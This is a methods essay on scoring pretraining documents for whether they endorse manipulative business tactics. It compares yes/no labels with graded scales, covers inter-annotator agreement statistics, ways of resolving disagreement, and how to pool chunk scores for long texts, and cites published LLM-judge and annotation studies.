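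There is decent evidence that LLM judges agree with experts more when the label is yes or no. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ResearchRubrics*, had LLM judges check 303 reports written by AI research tools against detailed criteria, and compared their verdicts with those of nine experts. Both marked each criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied. The judges' macro-F1 against the experts was 0.53 to 0.57. When Sharma and colleagues merged "partially satisfied" into "not satisfied", it rose to between 0.72 and 0.76. They conclude that partial credit adds ambiguity without helping to tell good reports from bad ones.

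Part of that rise comes from having fewer labels, which makes chance agreement more likely. Someone who guessed at random, but used each label in the right proportion, would have a macro-F1 of about 0.33 with three labels and 0.50 with two. The best three-label result, 0.567, covers 35% of the distance from chance to perfect agreement, and the best two-label result, 0.760, covers 52%. Agreement therefore improved, but by less than the raw scores did. Sharma and colleagues collected three-way verdicts and merged two of the labels afterwards, rather than asking the judges for a yes or no. Anyone who collects grades can do the same.

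Yes/no labels are easier to audit as well. An auditor can read 100 flagged documents, ask one question about each and report a plain error rate. With grades, the auditor has to decide whether a 3 that should have been a 2 counts as an error. Yes/no labels still leave hard cases, because someone has to label the staff handbook yes or no. On a graded scale with a threshold of 2, disagreement over whether the handbook deserves a 2 or a 3 is harmless because both scores meet the threshold.

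The case for long scales is weaker. *PersistBench* (2026), a benchmark for how chatbots use stored memories of their users, compares a 5-point and an 8-point rubric. Three judges gave exactly the same score 40% of the time on the 5-point scale and 10% of the time on the 8-point scale. Exact agreement tends to fall as a scale gets longer because there are more ways to differ, but the judges' scores also spread further apart relative to the length of the scale, with a normalised variance of 0.113 on 8 points and 0.073 on 5.

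The most thorough comparison of scales is *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), in which 12 graduate students and six LLMs rated the same 150 items from 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. The paper measured agreement between the average human score and the average LLM score with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when the scores are identical and falls if one side scores consistently higher.

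| Items | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 150 | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| Toxic statements | 0.862 | 0.832 | 0.834 |
| Moral choices | 0.891 | 0.843 | 0.857 |

The moral choices and toxic statements are the closest to endorsement, and the shortest range did best on both. But each of those results comes from 25 items, and the differences are small. Raters could also use fractions, so the experiment tests the range of the scale more than the number of categories, and it had no yes/no condition. It weakly supports using a short scale, but it doesn't support choosing five grades over two.

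Scores from different scales aren't interchangeable. When Li and colleagues compared each judge's scores for the same items across the three scales, agreement averaged 0.95 for toxic statements but only 0.74 for chatbot answers, where the weakest judge's agreement was 0.48. A researcher who changes the scale halfway through a project should therefore rescore the earlier documents rather than just multiply the old scores to fit the new scale.

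A five-grade scale also needs a description of each grade, and having an LLM write long descriptions may lower agreement. In Sharma and colleagues' tests, adding short examples to the criteria raised two-label agreement by 1 to 3 points, while having an LLM expand the criteria lowered it by about 20 points.

### Grades are ordered but not evenly spaced

Averaging the grades treats every step on the scale as the same size, even though the step from 1 to 2 separates reporting from endorsement and the step from 3 to 4 only means that the text also dismisses an objection.

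The share of documents that endorse a practice is a safer figure to report than the average grade, because the average depends on how the grades are numbered. Suppose grades run from 0 to 4, with endorsement starting at 2. A website with three documents graded 1, 1 and 4 averages 2.00, and one with grades 1, 2 and 2 averages 1.67, so the first looks worse. Renumbering the grades as 0, 1, 4, 5 and 6 keeps their order but widens the step into endorsement. The averages become 2.67 and 3.00, and the second site looks worse. Nobody has measured the spacing between grades, so there is no basis for choosing either ranking. Under both numberings, one third of the first site's documents and two thirds of the second's endorse the practice.

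Ordinary *kappa* measures agreement and corrects for chance, but it treats all mistakes alike. *Weighted kappa* penalises large mistakes more. With the usual quadratic weights, it equals 1 − D/E, where D is the average squared difference between the two sets of grades, and E is the average squared difference expected after randomly shuffling the judge's grades among the documents.

Suppose a person assigns the grades 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the five documents above. Judge A agrees except for giving the news report a 2. Judge B agrees except for giving the advice column a 4. Each judge matches the person on four of the five documents and has an ordinary kappa of 0.75.

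| | D | E | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 1/5 = 0.2 | 3.8 | 0.95 |
| Judge B | 16/5 = 3.2 | 4.0 | 0.20 |

That result makes sense for Judge B, who mistook a critic for an advocate. But squaring the differences still treats the steps between grades as equal. If a Judge C made only one mistake, giving the web shop tip a 4, the weighted kappa would be 0.96, almost the same as Judge A's. With a filter that deletes everything graded 2 or higher, Judge A's mistake would delete a news report, while Judge C's would change nothing. Weighted kappa should therefore be reported with precision and recall at the chosen threshold.

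*Ordinal regression* learns the spacing between grades from the data, whereas ordinary regression on the numbers 0 to 4 treats all steps as equal. The model gives each document a score s and learns a position c for each of the four boundaries between grades. The log-odds that a document lies above a boundary are s − c. If few documents fall between two boundaries, the model can place those boundaries close together.

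Ordinal regression still assumes that the grades lie along a single line. If dismissing an objection isn't a stronger form of recommending, grade 4 doesn't belong above grade 3, and moving the boundary between them won't help.

### A finer score from the judge's probabilities

Before a language model writes a grade, it computes a probability for every possible next token, including the digits 0 to 4. The software normally keeps only the most likely digit. The probabilities contain more information than that digit alone, as three invented cases show.

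| Document | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Most likely grade | Mean grade | Chance of 2 or above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade article | 0 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0 | 2 | 2.3 | 0.90 |
| Product manual | 0 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0 | 2 | 1.7 | 0.60 |
| Possible satire | 0.52 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.48 | 0 | 1.9 | 0.48 |

The trade article and the manual get the same most likely grade, but the judge leans towards recommendation for one and neutral reporting for the other. *TrustJudge* (2025) argues for the mean because it preserves differences that the most likely score turns into ties. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, tested four judges on pairs of chatbot answers for which people had chosen a winner. Across various prompts and test sets, the mean matched people's choices more often than the most likely score did in 92 of 120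 comparisons. *JudgeMoE* (2026), which combines several judges, reports that adding probability-based scores to the ordinary ones raised the average rank correlation from 0.263 to 0.367.

For endorsement, the last column, which adds up the probabilities for grades 2, 3 and 4, is probably more useful than the mean. The possible satire has a mean of 1.9, close to "presents it as ordinary", even though the judge gives that grade a probability of zero. The sum avoids this mistake and makes no assumption about the spacing between grades. It isn't an error rate, so someone has to check against human labels whether documents with a sum of 0.9 endorse a practice about 90% of the time.

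Asking for a score out of 100 is not a good substitute, because a judge may use only a few of the values. When Wang and colleagues used GPT-4o's most likely scores, 17% of pairs tied on a 9-point scale and 20% tied on a 99-point scale. With a small Llama model, the finer scale did reduce ties, from 35% to 24%.

The probabilities are less informative if the judge reasons before scoring. When GPT-4o wrote an explanation first, the typical spread of its probabilities shrank from 10% of the scale to 4%. This is a problem for the illustrative rubric, which requires the judge to quote its evidence before giving a verdict. Accuracy fell only slightly for GPT-4o (from 88.0% to 87.4%, using the mean) but more for the small Llama model (from 79.3% to 72.7%). Being able to check the quotations probably matters more than GPT-4o's 0.6-point loss. A researcher who wants both quotations and informative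 probabilities can run the judge several times on each document and count how often the grade is 2 or above, which takes several times the compute.

### "Controversial" as a middle label

Some safety classifiers have three labels. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of models from Alibaba's Qwen team that label chatbot prompts and answers as *safe*, *controversial* or *unsafe*. Content is controversial if its harmfulness depends on the context, or if different people or applications would classify it differently.

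The team had few examples of "controversial" samples, so they created the label from disagreement between models. They split their 1.19 million training samples in half. They trained strict and lenient models on each half by varying the ratio of safe to unsafe examples, then had these models label the other half. They labeled a sample "controversial" if the strict and lenient models disagreed on it.

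Users can then treat controversial content as unsafe (strict mode) or as safe (loose mode). These are the F1 scores of the 4-billion-parameter model on three sets of prompts:

| Test set | Trained with two labels | Three labels, strict mode | Three labels, loose mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 71.1 | 66.2 | 80.9 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 70.2 | 67.9 | 80.2 |
| Aegis | 86.1 | 90.9 | 75.3 |

The people who labelled Aegis applied a stricter standard than those who labelled the other two sets. The three-label model can fit either standard, whereas a two-label model has to commit to one. This is the best evidence here for choosing the threshold after scoring, but the comparison favours the three-label model a little, because its result on each test set comes from whichever mode did better. Even with that advantage, it beat the two-label model on only four of seven sets of chatbot answers.

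Qwen3Guard's middle label is based on disagreement, though, so it doesn't mean the same as grade 2. It would leave out the staff handbook if everyone agreed that the handbook presents its practice as ordinary. It would include the possible satire, because people might disagree about whether that deserves a 0 or a 4. A scorer should therefore record uncertainty separately from the grade.

### The case for many scores

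In *propella-1*, Idahl, Droste and colleagues (2026) argue that a single quality score hides too much, because a page can teach its subject well and still be out of date or full of marketing. They examined 10,000 documents from each of the five quality tiers of Nemotron-CC, a pretraining corpus, and found heavy marketing, padding and incomplete text even in the "high" tier.

Idahl and colleagues use their own models, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, to label every document for 18 properties. Eleven are ordered scales, such as commercial bias, which runs from "none" to "pure marketing". They kept only properties that would be useful for some concrete kind of filtering. Their rubric is about 8,000 words long and lists each property's permitted values, with examples and rules for choosing between neighbouring values.

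None of the properties measures endorsement. The nearest is content safety, whose guidelines distinguish discussing something harmful from promoting it. But the shop guide with the restarting timer could easily count as "safe", as it could under the Safety Pretraining prompt. The content safety scale runs from safe, through mild concerns, "not safe for work" and harmful, to illegal. An explicit love scene and a guide to self-harm are different kinds of problem, so it isn't obvious that one belongs a step above the other. The endorsement grade has the same weakness at grade 4.

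To check the labels, Idahl and colleagues compared them with Gemini 3 Pro's on 3,000 documents, using weighted kappa for the ordered scales and other measures for the rest. Their largest model scored 0.779 out of 1 overall, higher than several much bigger general-purpose models. So a small model can imitate a large one on many scales at once. The comparison doesn't show whether the labels are correct, because it involved no human labels, and large language models had also labelled nearly all the training data. Idahl and colleagues acknowledge this and say they haven't tested whether filtering by these properties improves a model.

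Producing extra scores adds little computation, because most of the computation goes into reading the document. The largest model processes 27 documents a second on one H100 chip and reads about 13 tokens for each one it writes. Checking takes more work, since each extra score needs its own human labels.

One score can be enough when the qualities it summarizes are correlated. In *DataMan*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025) rated documents from 1 to 5 on 13 qualities and once overall. Their best language model was trained on documents with an overall rating of 5, and it beat a model trained on 50% more text chosen without regard to quality. They attribute this to the overall rating's high correlation with the other ratings. Stance and severity need not be correlated. Adding the stance grade to the severity score would give the advice column (0 + 3) the same total as a page that calls restarting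 countdowns standard (2 + 1), although the column protects customers and the page helps to mislead them.

To check their ratings, Peng and colleagues had five people rate 20 documents, ten clearly good and ten clearly bad, and the judge agreed with the majority over 95% of the time. A similar test for endorsement would compare angry consumer columns with open advocacy and leave out the documents at grades 1 and 2, where a judge is most likely to go wrong. Those documents should make up most of the human-labelled sample, even if the published label is only yes or no.

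## How far do people disagree about these labels, and what should be done about it?

People often disagree about labels on tasks close to this one. In two large datasets on manipulation in conversation, the three people who labelled each dialogue all agreed only 67 to 73% of the time. This is a problem when testing an LLM judge against human labels, because the test depends on another group of people giving roughly the same labels.

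### Correcting for chance

The simplest measure is *raw agreement*, the share of documents to which two annotators give the same label. It is misleadingly high when one label is very common, because two people who almost always answer "no" will agree most of the time even if they ignore the documents. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. It equals (p − c) / (1 − c), where p is the raw agreement and c is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each annotator uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level.

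Cohen's kappa compares two annotators. *Fleiss' kappa* is for three or more labels per document, which can come from different people each time, and it calculates chance agreement from everyone's pooled labels. *Krippendorff's alpha* is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It can be calculated when some labels are missing and, like weighted kappa, can take the size of a disagreement into account.

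All three depend heavily on how common the labels are. Suppose two annotators each recognise 90% of the documents that endorse a target practice, wrongly flag 2% of the others, and make their mistakes independently. The table shows how they would label a random sample of 10,000 documents, of which 2% endorse a practice, and a sample of the same size enriched so that half do.

| | Random sample | Enriched sample |
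|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 166 | 4,052 |
| Only one flags | 420 | 1,096 |
| Neither flags | 9,414 | 4,852 |
| Raw agreement | 95.8% | 89.0% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 92.8% | 50.3% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.42 | 0.78 |

In the random sample, each annotator flags 376 documents, or 3.76%. If they flagged documents at random at that rate, both would flag 0.14% of documents and neither would flag 92.62%, so they would agree on 92.8%. Their actual agreement closes only 42% of the gap between 92.8% and 100%.

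The annotators are equally skilled in both samples. In the random sample they agree more often but have a much lower kappa. Most of that sample consists of recipes, match reports and other pages that nobody would flag. When one annotator flags a document, the other flags it only 44% of the time, compared with 88% in the enriched sample.

Some researchers use PABAK, a version of kappa adjusted for prevalence, which for yes/no labels is twice the raw agreement minus one. It would be 0.92 for the random sample, even though the annotators disagree about most of the documents that either of them flags. Publishing the counts lets readers calculate whichever measure they need.

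### Agreement on related tasks

No one appears to have published figures on how far people agree about whether a document endorses manipulation. Several datasets cover manipulation between people in conversation. *MentalManip* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) uses film dialogues, *SELF-PERCEPT* (Khanna, Seth and colleagues, 2025) uses transcripts of the reality show *Survivor*, and *Boosting Large Language Models for Mental Manipulation Detection* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses transcripts of unscripted web videos.

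Other researchers have measured how far people agree about what a text's author is doing. Mendu and colleagues had experts separate pages that promote a harm from pages that discuss it, and Ceron and colleagues had people label political stances. Becker, Sommer and colleagues (2025), in *The Moralization Corpus*, looked for *moralisations* in German texts, which are passages that invoke moral values to support a demand. Finding them is similar to separating endorsement from mention, since a passage can contain words like "justice" without demanding anything.

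| Source | Texts | Labels per text | Measure | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khanna and colleagues | 220 reality-show dialogues | 5, from students | Fleiss' kappa | 0.429 |
| Gao and colleagues | 5,000 video dialogues | 3, from trained students | Fleiss' kappa | 0.52 |
| Wang and colleagues | 4,000 film dialogues | 3, from students | Fleiss' kappa | 0.596 |
| Ceron and colleagues | 200 training documents | 2 | Cohen's kappa | 0.48 to 0.89, by issue |
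| Becker and colleagues | Five-sentence passages | 2, from people trained in linguistics | Cohen's kappa | 0.71 |
| Mendu and colleagues | 491 web pages | 2, from experts | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.77 |

These figures can't be used to rank annotators or methods, because the questions and samples differ. Mendu and colleagues' sample included pages unrelated to any harm, which are easy to agree on, and pornography, which is usually easy to recognise. Their experts also discussed the pages they disagreed about to refine the guidelines, and it is unclear from the paper whether the 0.77 was measured before or after those discussions.

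Most of these samples are also enriched. About 70% of the film dialogues and half of the reality-show dialogues are manipulative, because the researchers first filtered the material for likely cases. The same annotators would probably get a lower kappa on a random sample from a pretraining corpus.

Endorsement in documents might be easier to label than manipulation in conversation, because a sales guide often explains the trick, whereas someone reading a dialogue has to infer what the speaker intends. But an author who normalises a practice leaves things out, and labellers may not notice the omissions. Kappa might fall between 0.5 and 0.8 on an enriched sample, but this is only a guess.

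In Ceron and colleagues' study, two people labelled the same documents on eight issues. Kappa was 0.89 for environmental protection and 0.80 for restrictive migration policy, but only 0.55 for "liberal society" and 0.48 for restrictive financial policy. Few of the documents took a position on any one issue, so chance may account for part of the range. "Liberal society" is also a vaguer idea than environmental protection, which may have lowered agreement. In business writing, annotators would probably agree more on false deadlines than on wearing customers down. An average over all the practices would hide that difference, so agreement should be reported for each practice.

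### Which business tactics do people accept?

Annotators bring their own views of business to the task, and researchers have surveyed such views for decades. In *Extending and testing a five factor model*, Robinson, Lewicki and Donahue (2000) asked MBA students on a negotiation course to rate 30 deceptive tactics on a seven-point scale from appropriate to inappropriate. Based on the ratings, the tactics fell into five groups: traditional competitive bargaining, attacking an opponent's network, lying, misuse of information, and false promises. *Ethical and Unethical Bargaining Tactics* (1998) reports five similar groups in two samples of business students. Robinson and colleagues turned 16 of the items into a questionnaire called the Self-reported Inappropriate Negotiation Strategies (SINS) scale.

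The illustrative rubric includes lies about important facts but permits much of traditional competitive bargaining, such as opening with an inflated demand. It has no entry for attacking an opponent's network, for example by undermining a negotiator with her own boss, so a judge would have to decide whether that belongs under "other".

People also differ over how acceptable the tactics are. In Robinson and colleagues' survey, women tended to object to questionable tactics more than men, and students who rated themselves as competitive were more willing to endorse them. Willingness also varied with nationality, undergraduate subject and years of work experience, but it was not directly related to how well people negotiated. This is some evidence against Carr's claim that an executive who refuses to bluff is at a heavy disadvantage, although results from a course may not hold in business.

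Other surveys have found differences between countries and personalities. *Unethical Negotiation Tactics and Culture* (Sığrı, 2018) found that employees in Turkey approved of unethical tactics significantly more than employees in Bosnia-Herzegovina did. *Ethically questionable negotiation tactics in the Austrian workplace* reports that idealistic negotiators tended not to endorse pretending, deceiving or lying. PsyPost's *People with dark personalities more likely to use unethical tactics in negotiations* describes research in which managers with more antagonistic personality traits reported using all five types of tactic more often. In a second study, managers' endorsement also depended on the situation, so even the same person's standard can change.

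Asking whether a tactic is "acceptable" combines several questions. The Multidimensional Ethics Scale, which the marketing scholars R. Eric Reidenbach and Donald Robin introduced in the late 1980s, has a short form with eight items in three groups. *Moral equity* concerns whether an action is fair, just and right. *Relativism* concerns whether it is acceptable by tradition or culture, and *contractualism* concerns whether it breaks an unspoken promise or an unwritten contract. *A Multidimensional-Analysis of Selected Ethical Issues in Accounting* reports support for these three dimensions among accountants, but other researchers haven't always found the same ones.

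A car dealer could therefore say that inventing a rival buyer is unfair but normal in the trade, and that it breaches no understanding because buyers expect it. If a rubric asked only whether the tactic was acceptable, the dealer's label would depend on which of these judgments came to mind. The labels would also depend on where annotators were recruited, since those in Turkey might flag fewer documents than those in Bosnia-Herzegovina.

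The rubric avoids much of this by asking whether the author endorses the tactic, not whether the annotator does. Somebody who sees nothing wrong with inventing a buyer can still recognise advice to do so. But annotators' approval of a tactic could affect the labels, because people may overlook what they consider ordinary. Researchers could check by having annotators fill in the SINS questionnaire and testing whether the more tolerant ones flag fewer documents, though nobody appears to have done this.

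### Four ways to disagree about one sentence

Annotators can disagree about a document because the text is unclear, because the rubric is unclear, because they assume different facts, or because they have different values. All four could arise with this invented tip for people selling a used van:

> Tell buyers there's been a lot of interest. It gets them moving.

| Source of disagreement | One annotator | Another annotator | What would help |
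|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear text | Thinks the next line may add "but only if it's true" | Thinks the tip is complete | Show more of the document, or allow "undecidable" |
| Unclear rubric | Counts vague talk of interest as an invented fact | Counts only a specific rival offer | Add a rule and an example |
| Different facts | Assumes nobody has enquired | Assumes several people have | Say what to assume when the text is silent |
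| Different values | Calls it manipulation | Calls it ordinary haggling that buyers see through | Choose a standard and publish it |

Better guidelines don't help when an excerpt lacks the context needed to label it. Becker and colleagues used five-sentence excerpts and found some in which nobody could tell whether the writer was moralising, because the surrounding text was missing. For such cases, annotators as well as the judge should be able to choose the rubric's "undecidable" answer.

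Guidelines help most when the rubric is unclear. Gao and colleagues' annotators had to decide whether a dialogue contained language that influences, alters or controls somebody's mental state or perception for the manipulator's benefit. Taken literally, that includes cheering up a client before asking for an extra week. The annotators had little more than this definition to guide them, so a kappa of 0.52 isn't surprising.

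Written rules may not be enough, though. Becker and colleagues gave five people the same detailed instructions and 150 passages. Two student assistants with a few months on the project marked 23% and 24% of the passages as moralisations, while three experts with over a year on it marked 38% on average. The experts also agreed with each other more than the students did. Becker and colleagues think their definition of moralising is wider than the everyday one and that people get used to it. It's also possible that the experts, who include the project's leader, have absorbed each other's judgements.

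When annotators assume different facts, a rule can make their labels consistent but not necessarily correct. The students who labelled *Survivor* dialogues for Khanna and colleagues found shaming and anger fairly easy to recognise, but had trouble with accusation, denial and feigned innocence. Whether a denial is manipulative often depends on whether it is true, which the transcript may not show. Under the illustrative rubric, the judge must assume that a claim is true unless something in the text suggests otherwise. The van tip passes under that rule, though someone who knows used-van dealers well might find the rule naive.

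Disagreement about values is different because an annotator can understand the text, the rules and the facts and still think the label is wrong. Guidelines can get annotators to apply a standard they reject, but their labels will then agree only because the rubric's author decided what counts as manipulation.

Researchers could find out why two annotators disagree by asking each for a one-sentence reason, then showing both the rest of the document, pointing out the relevant rule and telling them what to assume about the facts. If the annotators still disagree, the cause is probably a difference in values. This takes perhaps ten minutes per document, so it suits a sample of 50 disagreements better than a whole dataset.

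Indirect evidence suggests that carelessness isn't the main cause. Gao and colleagues kept only annotators who scored at least 85% on a test of 100 film dialogues that earlier annotators had labelled unanimously. They also asked annotators to rate their confidence from 1 to 5. For each dialogue, they then calculated the winning label's share of the total confidence. This share averaged 0.87, which they take as a sign that agreement was mostly confident.

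But the 67% of dialogues with unanimous labels score 1 automatically, however unsure the annotators were. For the overall average to be 0.87, the split dialogues must average about 0.6. A two-to-one split would score 0.67 if all three annotators were equally confident, so the outvoted annotator must have tended to be more confident than the other two.

### Votes, experts and published standards

*Majority vote* is the simplest way to turn several labels into one, and Wang and colleagues and Khanna and colleagues both used it. But it gives a three-to-two split the same label as a unanimous vote. On divisive documents, the result also depends on who was asked. If 40% of people would say that a document endorses a practice, a majority of three randomly chosen annotators will say so about 35% of the time.

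A stricter method is to keep only the documents that all annotators labelled the same way. Wang and colleagues released one version of their dataset with all 4,000 dialogues and another with the 2,915 on which all three annotators agreed. Gao and colleagues did the same with 3,355 of their 5,000 dialogues, and used the unanimous versions of both datasets to evaluate their models. Unanimous documents are good for training because their labels contain fewer mistakes, but they make a test too easy because they leave out the disputed documents, where a judge most needs checking.

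*Adjudication* means that an expert settles the disagreements. Becker and colleagues did this after two annotators had labelled each passage. Another annotator then reviewed the passages identified as moralisations, but at first nobody rechecked the ones labelled neutral. When three experts went back over the neutral passages in the test set, they found another 278 moralisations. This brought the share of moralisations in the test set to 45%, compared with 18% in the parts that the experts hadn't rechecked. The original annotators had agreed fairly well, with a kappa of 0.71, but they had missed many of the same passages. Annotators can agree because they make the same mistakes, so an adjudicator should also read a random sample of the documents that no annotator flagged.

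Researchers can also *keep the distribution*, recording that three of five people chose "endorses" rather than just the majority label. They can then delete only documents where at least four of the five votes were "endorses", or average the votes to estimate prevalence. However, a few votes give only a rough idea of how a larger group would split. If 60% of people would say "endorses", the share among five annotators has a standard error of 22 percentage points. These errors mostly cancel out when averaged over several hundred documents, so distributions are more useful for describing a corpus than for deciding about a single page.

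The most elaborate option is to model each annotator. *Learning Moral Diversity* (Ren, Mitchell and Roughan, 2026) used 35,108 tweets, each labelled by three to eight of 23 annotators for five moral themes, such as fairness and loyalty. For each theme, a classifier predicted whether a particular annotator would label a tweet as expressing the virtue, the corresponding vice or neither.

They compared three versions of BERT, a small language model often used for classification. The first, ordinary version ignored who the annotator was. The second added three numbers per annotator, which made each of the three answers more or less likely for that person. The third and largest gave every annotator a separate final layer with 771 numbers. The average macro-F1 for predicting individual labels rose from 62.6 to 66.8 with the three numbers and to 72.8 with the separate layers. It rose most for authority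 and purity, two of the themes people agreed on least.

Much of the disagreement was therefore predictable. Some of it came from how readily people used each label, since Ren and colleagues did about as well when they replaced the three learned numbers with counts of each annotator's past answers. But a person's strictness could vary by label. Two annotators had similar leanings on care but opposite ones on fairness. Someone judging business writing might likewise be strict about hidden fees and relaxed about bluffing.

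The method is hard to use for filtering a corpus because it predicts a particular annotator's label, and web pages don't come with annotators. When Ren and colleagues averaged the predictions for all 23 people to get one label per tweet, the largest model did substantially worse than ordinary BERT at matching the aggregated human label. They attribute this to the data, since most annotators had seen only a small share of the tweets. The version with three numbers per person did about as well as ordinary BERT.

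For scoring endorsement, a model of the annotators would be more useful as a diagnostic tool than as a filter. If it showed that one person almost never flags the misclassification of workers, that would be a reason to talk to that person or hire more annotators before trusting the labels. Recording only demographic details would probably be less informative. Ren and colleagues had no such details, but they cite earlier work suggesting that the gains usually come from learning about individuals rather than from patterns shared by demographic groups.

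None of these methods determines what the label ought to mean, but researchers can *publish a named standard*, a fixed, versioned rubric that lists the practices it covers and how it resolves contested questions, such as whether a lie about one's limit counts. They would then describe a document as endorsing false scarcity under version 2 of that rubric, not simply as "manipulative". Critics could see which rule they object to and, if each practice has its own label, recalculate the results without it.

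A sensible approach is to label documents against a named standard, have an adjudicator settle disagreements about the text or the rules, and keep the full distribution of votes for the test documents. The adjudicator should not overrule votes that still differ because of values, since that would make the dataset look more certain than its labellers were.

### A judge that always agrees with itself

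An LLM judge can give the same answer every time, even to a question that divides people. Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 borderline documents, and for each one, 40% of people would say it endorses a practice. The average person would flag 400 of them. A judge that perfectly predicted the majority's view would flag none, every time it was run. A prevalence estimate based on that judge would be 400 documents too low, and nothing in the output would indicate the error.

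Becker and colleagues provide the best evidence that consistency is a poor guide to quality. They tested how well five LLMs recognised moralisations, using seven prompts for each model. The two weakest models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Small 3.2, were also the most consistent across prompts. Asking the models to explain their answers increased their agreement with each other but didn't consistently improve their accuracy. Han and Kim's rewritten rubrics had a similar effect.

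The models also shared a bias towards finding moralisations. They found them in 59% of the 150 passages that the students and experts labelled, far more than any human group did. Words like "duty" and "responsibility" often triggered the label, even in neutral descriptions or quotations. The models agreed with each other about as much as people did, but on different passages. They agreed that a passage was a moralisation in 43% of cases and that it wasn't in 24%, compared with 22% and 57% for the humans.

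GPT-4 Turbo made the same kind of mistake with manipulation. When Wang and colleagues checked 1,378 film dialogues that it had labelled manipulative, they agreed with only 464 of the labels, or 34%. These models are old, and a current one with a detailed rubric might do much better. But the results show why a panel of LLMs can't replace a panel of people, since the models can share a bias that a majority vote won't remove.

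A judge's probabilities may or may not reflect how much people disagree. A judge that is 60% sure could be predicting a 60/40 split among people, but a model can also be unsure about a sentence that people find easy, or sure about one that divides them. To check, researchers would need to compare the judge's probabilities with the actual splits on a few hundred documents, with perhaps ten human labels each.

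The same documents would allow a fairer test of the judge. If two annotators have a kappa of 0.6 with each other, it makes little sense to demand that the judge reach 0.9 with either of them. Researchers should report the judge's agreement with each annotator alongside the annotators' agreement with each other, and they should recruit annotators with different experience of business. If the judge agrees much better with salespeople than with consumer advisers, it is applying the salespeople's standard, and an average over both groups would hide that.

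## Should a long text be scored whole or in pieces?

Many small classifiers read at most 512 tokens (about 380 words) at a time. For a longer document, researchers can either ignore the rest or split the text into *chunks* that the classifier scores separately. An LLM judge can usually read the whole text at once, but it may overlook a short passage in the middle.

This invented chunk comes from a long magazine article:

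> When a widow says she needs to think, tell her the price goes up on Friday. If she cries, wait. Then say, "He would have wanted this settled."

On its own, the chunk reads like a sales manual, but it comes from an exposé. The sentence before it is "A former salesman gave me the firm's training script", and two pages later the reporter visits families who are still paying for headstones. A classifier that sees only the chunk will probably call it an endorsement, and nothing in the chunk shows that this is wrong.

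A hypothetical management book has twelve chapters. Eleven give sound advice on hiring, budgets and meetings, but chapter nine explains how to put off employees who ask about unpaid overtime until they give up or leave. A judge that gives the whole book one grade may well rate it harmless, because more than 90% of the text is harmless.

### Combining the chunk scores

Suppose a classifier scores each chunk from 0 to 1 for endorsement, and each document has twelve chunks. The sales manual in the last row mildly recommends dubious tactics on every page.

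| Document | Chunk scores | Maximum | Mean | Share above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposé | Eleven at 0.05, one at 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.125 | 8% |
| Management book | Eleven at 0.05, one at 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.125 | 8% |
| Sales manual | Twelve at 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 100% |

Taking the *maximum* assumes that one endorsing passage makes the whole document an endorsement, and that harmless chunks almost never score high. With a threshold of 0.8, the maximum flags the exposé and the book but not the manual.

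Taking the *mean* assumes that harmless text dilutes endorsement. This is reasonable for estimating how much of a corpus endorses manipulation, but a book can score low even if one of its twelve chapters endorses it. Using the *share above a threshold* makes the same assumption and discards how far above the threshold each chunk scores. The share is easier to explain, though, because "8% of this book endorses a target practice" is clearer to a reader than a mean of 0.125.

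*Learned pooling* replaces the fixed rule with a small model, which researchers train on documents that a person or an LLM judge has read whole. The model might learn that two high scores in a row are stronger evidence than two far apart. Training it requires many labelled long documents that resemble the rest of the corpus.

The exposé and the book have identical scores, so if the flagged chunk is in the same position in both, no rule that uses only the scores can separate them. A pooling model could separate them only if it also received some representation of each chunk's content. It might then learn that a sales script surrounded by passages about victims and regulators is usually a quotation.

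### How the maximum multiplies false alarms

Suppose the classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless chunks, and its errors are independent. The maximum rule would then wrongly flag a harmless document of 20 chunks with probability 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. If every document is this long and 2% of them endorse a target practice, the classifier's precision would be about 10% even if it missed none of that 2%.

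Lowering the false-positive rate for these documents to 1% would require the classifier to wrongly flag no more than about 0.05% of chunks. Researchers would need to test it on about 6,000 harmless chunks to confirm that rate with 95% confidence, even if it flagged none of them.

Real errors aren't independent, because chunks from one document share a subject, a style and often a quoted source. Suppose instead that all the false alarms fall in a tenth of the harmless documents, those with long quotations from manipulators, and that each chunk in those documents has a 10% chance of a false alarm. The overall false-alarm rate per chunk is still 1%.

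| Chunks in the document | Wrongly flagged, independent errors | Wrongly flagged, clustered errors | Wrongly flagged among documents that quote manipulators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 10% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 4.1% | 41% |
| 20 | 18.2% | 8.8% | 88% |
| 260 (a book of 100,000 words) | 92.7% | 10.0% | Nearly 100% |

Clustering halves the total number of false alarms for a 20-chunk document, but all those that remain are exposés, court reports and similar writing. The filter deletes most of the long criticism in the corpus, yet someone who looked only at the overall rate would think correlation had helped.

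Requiring two flagged chunks instead of one cuts the false-positive rate for 20-chunk documents from 18% to 1.7% if errors are independent. If errors cluster, the rule still flags 61% of the documents that quote manipulators. It also misses any book whose bad advice fits in a single chunk.

The table also shows that a threshold chosen on short web pages will flag far too many books. Researchers who use the maximum should measure false positives separately for short, medium and long documents, and set a threshold for each group.

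### What published filters do

Despite these problems, the maximum is the usual choice. Mendu and colleagues compared their judge with Perspective, Google's service for scoring toxicity. Because Perspective works best on short texts, they cut each web page into pieces of 500 characters, about 80 words, and took the highest score. At the threshold that did best on their development set, Perspective had a precision of 0.80 and a recall of 0.51.

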